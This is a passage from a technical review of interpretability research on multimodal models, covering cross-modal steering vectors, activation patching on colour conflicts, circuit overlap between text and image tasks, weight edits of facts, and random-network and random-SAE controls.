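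Text vectors appear to have a stronger effect on pictures in UniAR than in Liquid, even though UniAR has the lower recovery. Multiplying recovery by the AUC of the native image vectors gives a rough AUC for the transferred vectors, which is about 0.70 in UniAR and 0.55 in Liquid. The native image vectors were weak in Emu3.5 and Liquid, with average AUCs of 0.44 and 0.43 in the middle layers, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. Zeng and colleagues also attribute the recovery values above 1 mainly to weak image vectors. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, emotion vectors computed from two random halves of the image pairs could also differ considerably, while most other vectors hardly changed. For someone who just wants to control pictures in these two models, the text vector is still the better choice.

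In 14 of the 18 combinations of model, layer range and direction, even the native vector had almost no effect on left and right, so the low scores there are mostly not due to failed transfer. The exception is UniAR, whose image vector could move objects to some extent but whose text vector recovered less than a tenth of that effect. The method is poorly suited to position because it averages over all image tokens and then adds the same vector to each one, wherever it is in the picture.

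Averaging may also contribute to the low recovery of 0.32 for size in text. In a picture of a giant traffic cone, more tokens show the cone, so the average difference may partly represent "more subject, less background". Steering with this difference could enlarge objects in pictures without making a text mention anything large.

### Formal pictures and low-resolution prose

Some concepts belong to one modality, so their effect in the other isn't obvious. For UniAR, Zeng and colleagues computed a formality vector from pairs such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". None of the image prompts mentioned clothes or style, but steering towards formal language produced suits, dress shoes, neatly stacked laundry and a plainly typeset menu. Steering towards colloquial language made the scenes warmer and more cluttered.

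Steering images with a vector from English to French sentences gave houses mansard roofs and filled posters with invented French-looking words. It also made people look more feminine, which is unrelated to translation. Scenes explicitly set in East Asia still looked East Asian. A similar vector for Chinese mostly added lettering.

To steer text with a direction found in pictures, the team reduced pictures to 48 × 48 pixels and computed a resolution vector. Pushing text towards low resolution shortened one description from 65 words to 36 and made it contain the phrase "I'm not sure what I'm doing". Other vectors of the same size, including random ones, left answers at 57 to 73 words, so the shortening is specific to this direction. A motion-blur vector raised the probability of completing "the runner looks" with "blurry" from 6% to 99%. A camera-height vector worked well on pictures but never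 changed the most likely word in a text.

The team looked for prompts that could produce each effect, so these examples show that the effects can occur, but not how often. They also don't show that the model has a single concept of formality. Formal writing and formal clothes tend to occur together in the world, and presumably in training data, so the model could have learned to associate two separate concepts, which would produce the same pictures.

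### Separate regions, related directions

Pictures and sentences occupy separate regions in UniAR's middle layers. The average happy picture is 53 times further from the average happy sentence than from the average sad picture. But the direction from sad to happy is partly similar in the two modalities, with a cosine similarity of 0.47 between the direction computed from pictures and the one computed from sentences.

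The factor of 53 is partly due to how the team built the pairs. The happy and sad pictures are edits of the same scenes, so their averages differ almost only in expression and are very close together. The ratio therefore compares the modality gap with the effect of one small edit. Cosine similarities between the hidden states would be even harder to interpret, because a random image token and a random text token already have a similarity of 0.65 in these layers.

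The next table shows the geometry and the steering results for the same layers. The distance ratio is the distance between the average picture and the average sentence for one pole of the concept, divided by the distance between the average pictures for the two poles.

| Concept in UniAR's middle layers | Distance ratio | Cosine of text and image directions | Recovery in images | Recovery in text |
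|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 17 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Emotion | 53 | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Age | 25 | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Cleanness | 10 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Chaos | 12 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Depth | 7 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Size | 15 | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Left or right | 40 | −0.02 | 0.07 | Native vector too weak |

For text vectors steering images, recovery tends to rise with the cosine (rank correlation 0.76 over seven concepts and three layer ranges), but the correlation was close to zero or slightly negative in Emu3.5 and Liquid. For image vectors steering text, it was 0.47 in Emu3.5 and 0.69 in Liquid. These values fell to 0.04 and 0.35 when the team used the transferred vector's own AUC instead of recovery, so much of the apparent link in this direction came from differences in how well the native vectors worked.

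Depth is the most surprising case because its two directions are nearly at right angles, yet each steers the other modality almost as well as that modality's own vector does. Suppose, for example, that only the first of three numbers affects how near an object appears, and the other two hold incidental differences between the pairs. If the text vector is (0.2, 0.98, 0) and the image vector is (0.2, 0, 0.98), their cosine similarity is only 0.04, but they transfer perfectly because both increase the first number by the same amount. A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't rule out a shared direction, though the model could also have two separate routes to the same effect.

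If the text and image vectors were independent noisy estimates of one direction, averaging them should cancel some of the noise and improve steering. In a test on text output over six concepts, the text vector alone had an AUC of 0.56, the image vector 0.47 and their equal average 0.55. Replacing the image vector in the average with a random direction gave 0.50, so the image vector added only slightly more than noise. This counts against the simplest version of the shared-direction account, although a judge this noisy could miss a small improvement.

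### Why another study found transfer in only one direction

Wang and Li (2026) reached a more negative conclusion in *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?*. As Zeng and colleagues describe their results, vectors derived from text steered image generation well, but vectors derived from images had little success with text, even in models that generate images token by token. The studies differ in several ways:

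| | Wang and Li | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | BAGEL, with separate weights and training objectives for text and images | UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, with shared weights and one objective |
| Source of image vectors | Contrasting texts | Edited pictures |
| Text output | Answers to closed questions | Open descriptions |

Separate weights may explain part of the disagreement, because the layers that generate text in BAGEL never learned to process the hidden states of the layers that generate images. The form of the output also matters. When Zeng and colleagues asked UniAR whether a shot was taken from above or below, it answered "above" at every strength of the camera-height vector. The probabilities had shifted, but a study that recorded only the answer would have found no effect.

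The two studies' results are also closer than their main claims suggest. Both found that steering works more easily from text to images than from images to text, and recoveries into text in Emu3.5 and Liquid were often below 0.5. UniAR, which transferred best from images to text, takes its image codes from an encoder already aligned with language. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, for example by applying vectors from edited pictures to BAGEL, so it is unclear which matters most.

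### Text directions in image understanding

A steering vector may change how a vision-language model interprets pictures. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They computed vectors from text-only language models and added them to vision-language models built on those language models.

In one demonstration, researchers gave PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image and added the direction for "red" to the image tokens at layer 20. The direction came from an SAE trained on the underlying language model. As the direction's strength increased, the model's most likely colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The direction still worked even though the model had since been trained on images.

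For spatial relations, the most successful method was a mean shift:

$$m=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}h(w_j)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}h(t)$$

Here the $w_j$ are spatial words in a set of sentences and $S$ contains other words from the same sentences. The next table gives accuracy on spatial-relation questions from CV-Bench, a visual benchmark, depending on where the team added this vector. The prompting column gives accuracy with the best of 30 written instructions, chosen on a separate training set.

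| Model | No steering | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% |

The largest gain is 7.3 percentage points, but most of the improvement comes from steering the text tokens. That helps the model answer questions about pictures, but it isn't transfer from text to image tokens. Steering only the image tokens changed accuracy by +2.7, −0.7 and +3.3 points. The scores are all consistent with a test of 150 questions. If that was its size, these changes amount to four more correct answers, one fewer and five more, which could easily be chance. Counting improved by at most 3.3 points. The team's summary post, *text steers vision*, gives much larger figures, 15.8% for spatial tasks and 34.2% for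 counting, so the benefit appears to depend heavily on the test.

The spatial gains don't conflict with the left-right failure in unified models, because the vectors represent different things. Suppose the first number in a toy space indicates whether a word is spatial, and the second indicates which side it refers to:

| Item | Vector |
|---|---|
| "left" | (1, 1) |
| "right" | (1, −1) |
| Non-spatial words | (0, 0) |
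| Spatial words minus other words (Gan and colleagues) | (1, 0) |
| "left" minus "right" (Zeng and colleagues) | (0, 2) |

The two vectors are at right angles. Adding (1, 0) may make the model give more weight to spatial relations in general, and the model can then determine the side from the picture without the vector pushing the answer towards left or right. Zeng's vector has to push the answer towards one side.

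Directions from text can also affect how models respond to unsafe images. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Mancini and Sebe (2026) found that directions that make a language model refuse requests also work with image and video input. The effect depends on the layer, the strength and how well the model aligns the modalities.

### Steering towards a neighbourhood

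All these methods assume that one direction suits the whole space. In August 2026, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) proposed a local alternative in *Through the LENS*. They divided the hidden states of a layer into 8,192 overlapping neighbourhoods, each with a centre $\mu_k$ and ten directions along which its members vary. To steer towards the concept of a neighbourhood, they move a hidden state $x$ part of the way to its centre:

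$$x'=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\mu_k$$

A neighbourhood counts as text-dominated if at least 80% of its members are text tokens, vision-dominated if at least 80% are visual tokens, and mixed otherwise. A vision-language model labelled 1,000 randomly chosen neighbourhoods based on their typical image patches and words.

For each concept and strength, a judge rated eight outputs from 0 to 2 for how well they matched the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the average concept rating $c$ and the average fluency rating $f$:

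$$\text{score}=\frac{2cf}{c+f}$$

An output that is on the right subject but nearly unreadable ($c=2$, $f=0.2$) scores only 0.36, while one with 1.1 on both measures scores 1.1. The researchers kept each concept's best score over all strengths and reported the median over concepts, so the figures show what steering can achieve with a well-chosen strength.

In LLaVA-1.5 at layer 8, moving visual tokens towards text-dominated centres scored 1.244, close to the 1.307 for vision-dominated centres. Moving text tokens towards vision-dominated centres scored 0.921. The ratio of these scores wouldn't be a recovery like Zeng's, because the text-dominated and vision-dominated neighbourhoods represent different concepts. This layer had no mixed neighbourhoods, so steering worked across modalities even though the hidden states were separate, much as it did in UniAR.

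The strong results may have a simpler explanation than shared concepts. The strength $\alpha$ went up to 0.8, which leaves only a fifth of the original vector. At such strengths, the method nearly replaces a visual token with a typical text vector, which a language model can be expected to interpret. The score of 0.921 is more informative, because in that test the model had to interpret typical image vectors in the positions of words.

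Kachko and colleagues also tried difference vectors computed from sentences. When they added these to visual tokens to evoke vision-dominated concepts, the score was only 0.094. Their vectors acted at a single layer and on a plain grey input image, whereas Zeng's acted at several layers on every image token as the model produced it, which may explain the apparent contradiction between their results. When people rated 80 outputs from two models, the median score was 1.64 for moving towards centres, 1.43 for naming the concept in the prompt and 0.30 for difference vectors.

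### Transfer without reliance

Successful transfer shows that the layers after the intervention respond to the same vector in a similar way for text and images. As with any steering result, it doesn't show that the model uses the vector without the intervention. For example, a model might recognise smiles in photographs through one direction and happy words through another, and a later layer might produce cheerful output in response to either. Adding the text direction to image tokens would then produce cheerful output, even though real photographs never activate that direction.

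Steering strength also matters. Scaling every vector to length 1 hides how far apart happy and sad inputs normally are. If their average difference $v_\ell$ has a length of 4, moving the hidden state by 2 in either direction from a neutral input covers the normal range, while moving it by 15 goes far outside. Researchers could show whether a transferred vector works within that range by reporting $\alpha$ as a multiple of $\|v_\ell\|$ for the modality they steer. A vector that works only far outside the range may still be useful for control, but it is weak evidence of how the model processes an ordinary picture. To test whether the model normally uses the direction, a researcher has to remove it from an ordinary run and check whether the model can still tell happy faces from sad ones.

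## Removing and swapping representations to see what the model uses

Researchers test whether a model needs a representation in an ordinary run by removing part of it, replacing it with its counterpart from another run, or editing the weights that produce it. These interventions may change the output simply by damaging the model, or leave the output unchanged because the model has the same information elsewhere.

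### Projecting a concept out of hidden states

The projection that reduces the modality gap in embeddings can also remove a concept with direction $t$ from a hidden state $h$:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,\frac{h\cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\,t$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the whole component along $t$, but some of the concept can remain if $t$ is slightly wrong. Suppose a visual token has the vector (4, 3) and represents "fork" along (0.8, 0.6), but the researcher uses $t$ = (1, 0). The projection leaves (0, 3). A later layer that measures "fork" along the true direction would get 5 before the projection and 1.8 after it, which may still be enough for the model to mention the fork.

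If the output stays the same, the model may not use the concept at that layer, $t$ may be the wrong direction for it, or other tokens may hold the same information. If the output changes, and removing an equally large part along a random direction doesn't have the same effect, the model depends on something along $t$.

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used this method to remove invented objects from captions. They ran an object's name through the language model and took the hidden state of its last token as $t$. At one layer, they then subtracted this direction from every visual token that had a positive dot product with it. They tried this on 5,000 COCO photographs, separately for each object that a caption mentioned, and checked whether the new caption still mentioned it.

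| Model | Invented objects that disappeared | Real objects that disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 83.3% | 16.2% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 86.0% | 6.9% |

In practice, the invented objects are not known in advance, so the team treated an object as invented if the logit lens gave its name a low probability at every visual token and layer. On 500 other photographs, removing these objects cut the number of invented objects from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP (25.7%) and from 583 to 444 in LLaVA (23.8%). Both comparisons use beam search, which tracks several candidate captions at once. Always choosing the most likely next word gave 512 and 532 invented objects without editing, and the edited beam search captions had only 18% and 17% fewer than that.

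Jiang and colleagues concluded that invented objects are easier to erase because the visual tokens represent them more weakly, and the logit lens results support this. However, besides erasing an object, the edit pushes the model away from the object's word. The team set $\alpha$ to 1.5 for InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA, and at 3.5 the part along $t$ becomes −2.5 times its original value. In the toy example, the "fork" score falls from 5 to −6.2. At still higher strengths, the captions became nonsensical.

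When Neo and colleagues replaced an object's patches and their neighbours, LLaVA 1.5 lost most of its correct answers. But subtracting the direction of an object's name from all visual tokens removed only 6.9% of real objects from captions. Although the tasks differ, the results together suggest that the patches contain the information LLaVA needs, and that much of it lies outside the direction of the name.

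### Edits that leave the chosen word unchanged

In September 2026, Lee, Lee and Park (2026), in *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination*, examined a related edit that builds the projection into the weights. It compares the hidden states for truthful and false captions and collects the main directions of difference as the columns of a matrix $V$. It then changes a layer's weights $W$ to

$$W'=(I-VV^{\top})\,W$$

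so that the layer can no longer write anything along those directions. The hidden states come from teacher forcing, in which the model processes a finished caption instead of generating its own.

To test whether this edit changes which word the model chooses, the team took each invented object in LLaVA's own captions and compared the invented word's score with that of a truthful one. The edit reordered many candidate words, but in most cases the gap between these two scores hardly changed. For example, if the invented word "bench" scores 5.0 and the truthful word "tree" scores 4.6, raising "tree" to 4.7 still leaves "bench" in the caption.

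The edit helped somewhat, because some words are nearly tied and a small shift can reverse their order. In LLaVA 1.5, the share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 24.3% to 20.5%, although the error ranges overlap slightly. The edit also reduced attention to visual tokens by an average of 7.5% in the upper half of the model, which suggests that directions found in text can disturb how the model uses the image.

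The team's own method, DARE, adds directions taken from the moments just before the model generates an invented word and from pairs of photographs with and without an object. It lowered the share of captions with invented objects to 14.9% and the loss of attention to 2.3%. The gains were smaller in newer models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, the share of captions with invented objects fell from 36.4% to 33.2%.

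These findings weaken the earlier interpretation of the 2024 numbers, but not the numbers themselves, which came from counting objects in generated captions. The 2026 tests also used a different method, editing weights with directions from whole captions rather than object names. A drop in invented objects could mean that the edit removed the cause of the invention, but it could also come from changing the outcome of close decisions or how the model attends to the image. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure the margin and the attention for the 2024 method too.

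### Swapping hidden states between runs

Activation patching avoids choosing a direction, because it replaces whole vectors with vectors that the same model computed for another input. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version for questions with one right and one wrong answer word:

1. Run the model on the image and the question, and store its internal vectors (the clean run).
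2. Run it again with enough random noise in the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance (the corrupted run).
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but restore one component of one layer to its clean value (the patched run).
4. In each run, compute $\Delta$, the score of the right word minus that of the wrong word.

The share of the effect that the component restores is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

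If $\Delta$ is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the component restores 60% of the drop in $\Delta$.

Noise can put the model into states that no real image would produce, so many researchers instead swap in vectors from a second image that differs in one property, such as the same banana in another colour. If swapping some vectors changes the answer, those vectors carry the colour difference in a form that later layers can use. Swapping only one direction within a vector is riskier, because it can change the answer through a pathway that is normally inactive (the subspace patching illusion).

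A large change can also simply mean that the intervention damaged the model. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that copying hidden states from early layers of Qwen2-VL-2B's language model into its last three layers lowered the answer's score from 15.8 to between 1.0 and 2.3, and the model collapsed. The last layers had received vectors in a form they never receive in normal use, so the collapse is weak evidence of what the early layers contribute. Copying early layers of the image encoder into its final layer changed the score by less than 0.7.

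### The blue banana

A photograph of a blue banana conflicts with what a model has learned about bananas. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues studied such conflicts in ten vision-language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (April 2026), and reported patching results for nine of them. For each of 100 objects, they stored the model's hidden states from a picture of the object in its usual colour, then inserted them at one layer while the model processed a picture of the object in an altered colour. They counted a flip when the model's answer changed from the altered colour to the usual one.

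| Model | Flips when replacing all tokens | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Replacing only the last token, the usual method for text-only models, flipped 0 to 1% of the answers. The researchers attribute this to the colour being spread over many image tokens. If only the last token changes, the image tokens still represent a blue banana, and later layers can copy "blue" from them into the last token again.

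In the main result, 60 to 84% of answers flip when the hidden states of all tokens are replaced. Each later layer receives only the hidden states of the layer before it, so once all of those are replaced, the rest of the computation is the same as in the yellow-banana run and the model chooses the same next word. This would happen at any layer, so the result can't show that the chosen layer is special. It also explains why no answer changed in the opposite direction.

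The main evidence comes from comparing image tokens with text tokens. In most of the models, replacing the image tokens alone at the patched layer produces almost the whole effect, so the patch has to cover them but not necessarily the entire sequence. Qwen2-VL-7B is an exception. Replacing its image tokens flipped 57 answers and replacing its text tokens flipped none, but replacing both flipped 82. For at least 25 objects, then, the text tokens mattered only in combination with the image tokens, so testing the text tokens alone would have wrongly suggested that the model doesn't use them.

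These results hold for one kind of question and one depth in each model. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used patching to trace how visual information moves through a model. For questions about relations between objects, the information passed from the image tokens to the question's tokens and then to the last token. For object recognition, the question's tokens did not relay the information in this way. The pattern was similar in Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

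Patching the last token is sometimes useful. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses that position for similar colour conflicts and cites earlier work that found it the most important one. Differences in which layer is patched explain much of the apparent disagreement. A model computes its next word from the last token's final hidden state, so replacing that state at the last layer must change the answer, even if replacing the token's state at a middle layer has no effect.

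### Wrong answers despite the right evidence

When a model calls a blue banana yellow, it may have failed to represent the blue, or it may have represented it and answered "yellow" anyway. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained linear probes to detect the colour and found that they worked about equally well whether the model's answer was right or wrong. The distance between the hidden states for blue and yellow bananas was also similar in both cases, and it predicted whether an answer would be right barely better than chance.

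The paper contrasts this with the gap between the final scores for the two colour words, which correlated strongly with success across seven models (0.85). The study counts an answer as a success when the colour shown gets the higher score, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed. The probe results are better evidence that the information was present.

In October 2026, *Encoded but Unused* estimated how common such errors are with ordinary photographs. It tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 images. For each wrong answer, one probe checked whether the model had located the object. Another used the logit lens at every layer to check whether the right attribute ranked above its alternatives in the object's visual tokens. Both probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

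Probes make mistakes, so the paper also derives a lower bound. Let $m$ be the share of errors in which the probes find no evidence, and $m_-$ the same share after the researchers add noise to the object in the picture. The share of errors with the evidence present is then at least

$$1-\frac{m}{m_-}$$

For LLaVA, $m$ is 15.6%, and the reported bound of 77.5% implies that $m_-$ is about 69%. Qwen's bound is 61.0%. The formula assumes that the probes miss the evidence at least as often when it is absent as when the object is noisy. This assumption could fail if a probe often guesses from other cues, for example by detecting "red" in a fire engine because fire engines are usually red.

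The researchers also multiplied the attention weights on the object's visual tokens by about 7.4 at every layer, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found the evidence and 12% of the other errors. It also made nearly 5% of the previously correct answers wrong. The higher correction rate where the probes had found the evidence fits the idea that these models often fail to use what they represent, but objects with detectable evidence may also be larger or clearer, which would make errors about them easier to correct.

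Calling the evidence "unused" in these errors may be too strong, because the model might use it and still give more weight to something else, as the blue banana suggests. Steering can sometimes shift that balance. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues added the average difference between altered and usual pictures to all tokens, which raised accuracy on colour questions by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points in three models. In InternVL2, this worked best at layer 3. At layer 26, where the colour shown usually overtakes the expected one, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

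Models also handle conflicts worse when the surprising information comes from an image rather than text. In *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026), untuned models scored 2.8% on counting conflicts with images and 60.4% with text.

### The same task in text and in images

If a model has one mechanism for counting, it should use the same parts to count bananas in a photograph and in a list of words. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025) tested this in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. The study used paired text and image versions of five tasks: counting, arithmetic, naming the colour of an object from its position, recalling facts about people and landmarks, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

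For each version, they looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and neurons that can perform the task. They estimated how much the answer would change if each component's activation came from a prompt with a different answer. Patching every component separately would have taken too many runs, so they used gradients to approximate this effect. Then they kept the top-ranked components, replaced the activations of all others, and enlarged the circuit until it preserved over 80% of the model's performance.

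On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components. The overlap depended on which part of the prompt the components were processing:

| Part of the prompt | Average overlap, corrected for chance | Effect of exchanging this part of the circuit between modalities |
|---|---|---|
| Data (the image, or the text that replaces it) | Almost 0% | Performance falls to the level of random components |
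| Question | 12% | Little change |
| Last token, which produces the answer | 38% | Little change |

The overlap is the number of components the two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them, so it can't reach 100% when the circuits differ in size. Text circuits contained 7% of the components on average and image circuits 15%. At those sizes, the overlap would be only 7/15, or 47%, even if the text circuit lay entirely inside the image circuit. The low figures still show substantial separation, but comparing them with 100% exaggerates it.

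The two circuits use mostly different components to process the question, but the exchange test shows that either set can replace the other. The model therefore has some redundancy, and listing the most important components is a poor way to count its mechanisms. Only the processing of the data is specific to one modality.

Nikankin and colleagues then found that visual tokens become more similar to the matching text tokens in later layers. By then, the model has already moved much of their information to the question and the last token. So the team copied visual tokens from later layers back into earlier ones and let the model process them again. Accuracy on image tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the accuracy gap with the text versions of the tasks.

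The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL's factual recall to 17.8 for Pixtral's sentiment judgements. The extra processing alone may explain some of the gains, but doing the same to text prompts helped less in about 79% of cases. The team also reports the best combination of layers for each task, which may make the gains look larger than if the layers had been fixed in advance.

### Editing a fact in the weights

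Editing weights tests whether text and images draw on the same stored fact. Suppose a layer's weight matrix $W$ turns a vector $k$, which represents "apple", into a vector that helps to produce "red". To make it produce a new vector $v^*$ for "blue", the simplest edit is

$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ now gives $v^*$, and inputs at right angles to $k$ give the same output as before. Practical editors such as MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit spread the change over several layers and are designed to leave other facts intact.

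If editing some of a model's weights changes its answer about the colour of apples from red to blue, those weights can control that answer. This doesn't prove that they originally stored the colour, because a strong enough change to other weights might have the same effect. If the model still draws red apples, the picture may depend on other weights, or the edit may be too weak or too closely tied to one wording.

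*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,971 subjects in three models that generate both text and images. Some edits changed a visible attribute, such as colour or shape, and others changed a relation, such as a person's occupation. The image prompts never revealed the new fact, and a vision-language model judged whether each picture showed it. For each model, the table gives the editor with the best direct image score. In the last two columns, the edited model first wrote out its stored facts about the subject, and this text became part of the image prompt.

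| Model and editor | New answer in text | New fact in picture | New fact stated in reasoning | New fact in picture after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1, PMET | 72.2% | 9.7% | 53.6% | 28.3% |
| BLIP3o-4B, PMET | 76.3% | 18.5% | 53.2% | 19.3% |
| OmniGen2, AlphaEdit | 76.4% | 11.5% | 58.9% | 17.9% |

The paper's summary contrasts a text score of about 92% with an image score of 18.5%, but these come from different models, and the 92% covers only relations. With the same model and editor, the scores are 76.3% for text and 18.5% for images, which is still a wide gap.

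Part of that gap is unrelated to images, because the text score requires only the first token of the new answer, in response to the exact statement that the researchers edited. When they placed the same object in a realistic scene, the text score fell by roughly 70%. Many edits therefore fail to carry over even from one sentence to another. The reasoning column better measures what the model can say about the new fact, and the picture scores are well below that too. The main results also don't include a score for unedited models, whose pictures might sometimes pass by chance, or for prompts that state the new fact outright, which would show how often the generator can draw it at all.

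All three models pass hidden states from a language model to a separate diffusion generator. Gao and colleagues measured how far the PMET edits moved the average of the vectors that the generator receives. The cosine distance from the unedited model was only 0.018 to 0.031. With reasoning, the distance rose to between 0.064 and 0.154, and the increase was largest in Ovis-U1, where reasoning also helped most. In these models, an edit can change a word and still leave the image generator's input almost unchanged.

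### How steering can transfer between separate mechanisms

The transfer of steering vectors that Zeng and colleagues found in unified models need not contradict either set of results, because separate components can write to the same direction. Suppose one attention head adds 2 to the first number of a two-number hidden state when it processes the word "smiling", and another head adds 2 to the same number when it processes a smile in a picture. The two circuits share no heads, but a later layer that turns this number into cheerful output will respond to the vector (2, 0) in both modalities. This fits the exchange test, in which the parts that processed the data were specific to one modality, but those that handled the question and the answer were interchangeable.

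A steering vector adds "blue" directly, whereas a fact edit changes how the model connects "apple" with a colour. A model could have one direction for "blue" in both modalities but use separate weights to make that connection in sentences and in pictures, in which case an edit would change only one of the two connections. Steering is also more forceful, because Zeng and colleagues added their vectors to every image token at several layers. Unlike the three edited models, their models generate text and image codes with the same weights.

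Repeating the fact edits in UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid would distinguish between these explanations. If edited facts still did not appear in pictures, the separate image generator could not be the main reason. A researcher could also ask UniAR to draw a happy chef and project the happiness direction found in sentences out of the image tokens as the model generates them. If this removed the smile, but removing equally large components along random directions did not, the model would need the happiness direction to draw the smile.

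## Controls that separate a finding from an artefact

In a control, a researcher repeats a procedure under conditions where it should fail, for example by replacing a happiness direction with random directions of equal size. If the procedure still succeeds, the original result may be an artefact. Most of the studies below tested text-only or image-only models, but researchers use the same methods on multimodal models.

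### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests, it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results from neural networks with random weights. Testing many SAE features carries the same risk. If a researcher tests 4,096 features for a link with the word "dog" and accepts any link that would appear by chance 5% of the time, about 205 features will pass even if none has a real link.

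Correcting for the number of tests doesn't rule out every artefact. In the paper's example, a probe classified film reviews as positive or negative better than chance, using hidden states from a language model with random weights. Positive and negative reviews contain different words, and random weights don't erase that difference. A probe on a trained model should therefore beat the same probe on a randomised copy of the model, not just chance.

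Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs for Pythia language models with SAEs for copies of those models with random weights. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Another language model described each SAE feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature. In the largest model tested, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and randomised versions. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

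The features still differed, because those in the randomised models mostly responded to one or a few words at every layer, while those in the trained models became less specific to single words in later layers. A random network gives the word "yak" similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a "yak" feature whose high score is accurate, although the network has learned nothing about yaks. An untrained image encoder might likewise separate blue patches from green ones and produce a convincing "sky" feature.

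Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may correctly describe the simple computation a random network performs. According to the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers considered the results valid but attributed them partly to the scoring procedure. Under either explanation, a high score is still not evidence that training produced the feature.

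### Random dictionaries

Another control keeps the trained model but makes part of the SAE random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. The table shows results for one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best feature, with 0.5 as chance. The editing score measures whether changing the features alters one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering other facts.

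| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions stay near random starting values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the two baseline scores come from different dictionaries, and no single baseline does well on everything. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

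The "near random" control also leaves a lot of room for learning, because each direction only has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction $r$. If $f$ is a useful direction at right angles to $r$, the SAE can learn $0.8r+0.6f$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $f$. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with $f$. The two versions with fixed parts are therefore the stricter controls, and they are clearly worse at editing.

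The automatic interpretability score was almost the same for the near-random SAE (0.88) and the trained one (0.90). Good reconstruction was also weak evidence that an SAE had found the right directions. In artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones. Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, though only by looking at example images. Some trained features were clearer, but many in two of the four layers remained ambiguous. They present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

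Other results support trained dictionaries more strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE features for tasks such as matching terms across languages. The trained SAE significantly beat a random one of the same width and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random one did worse than the unprocessed hidden states.

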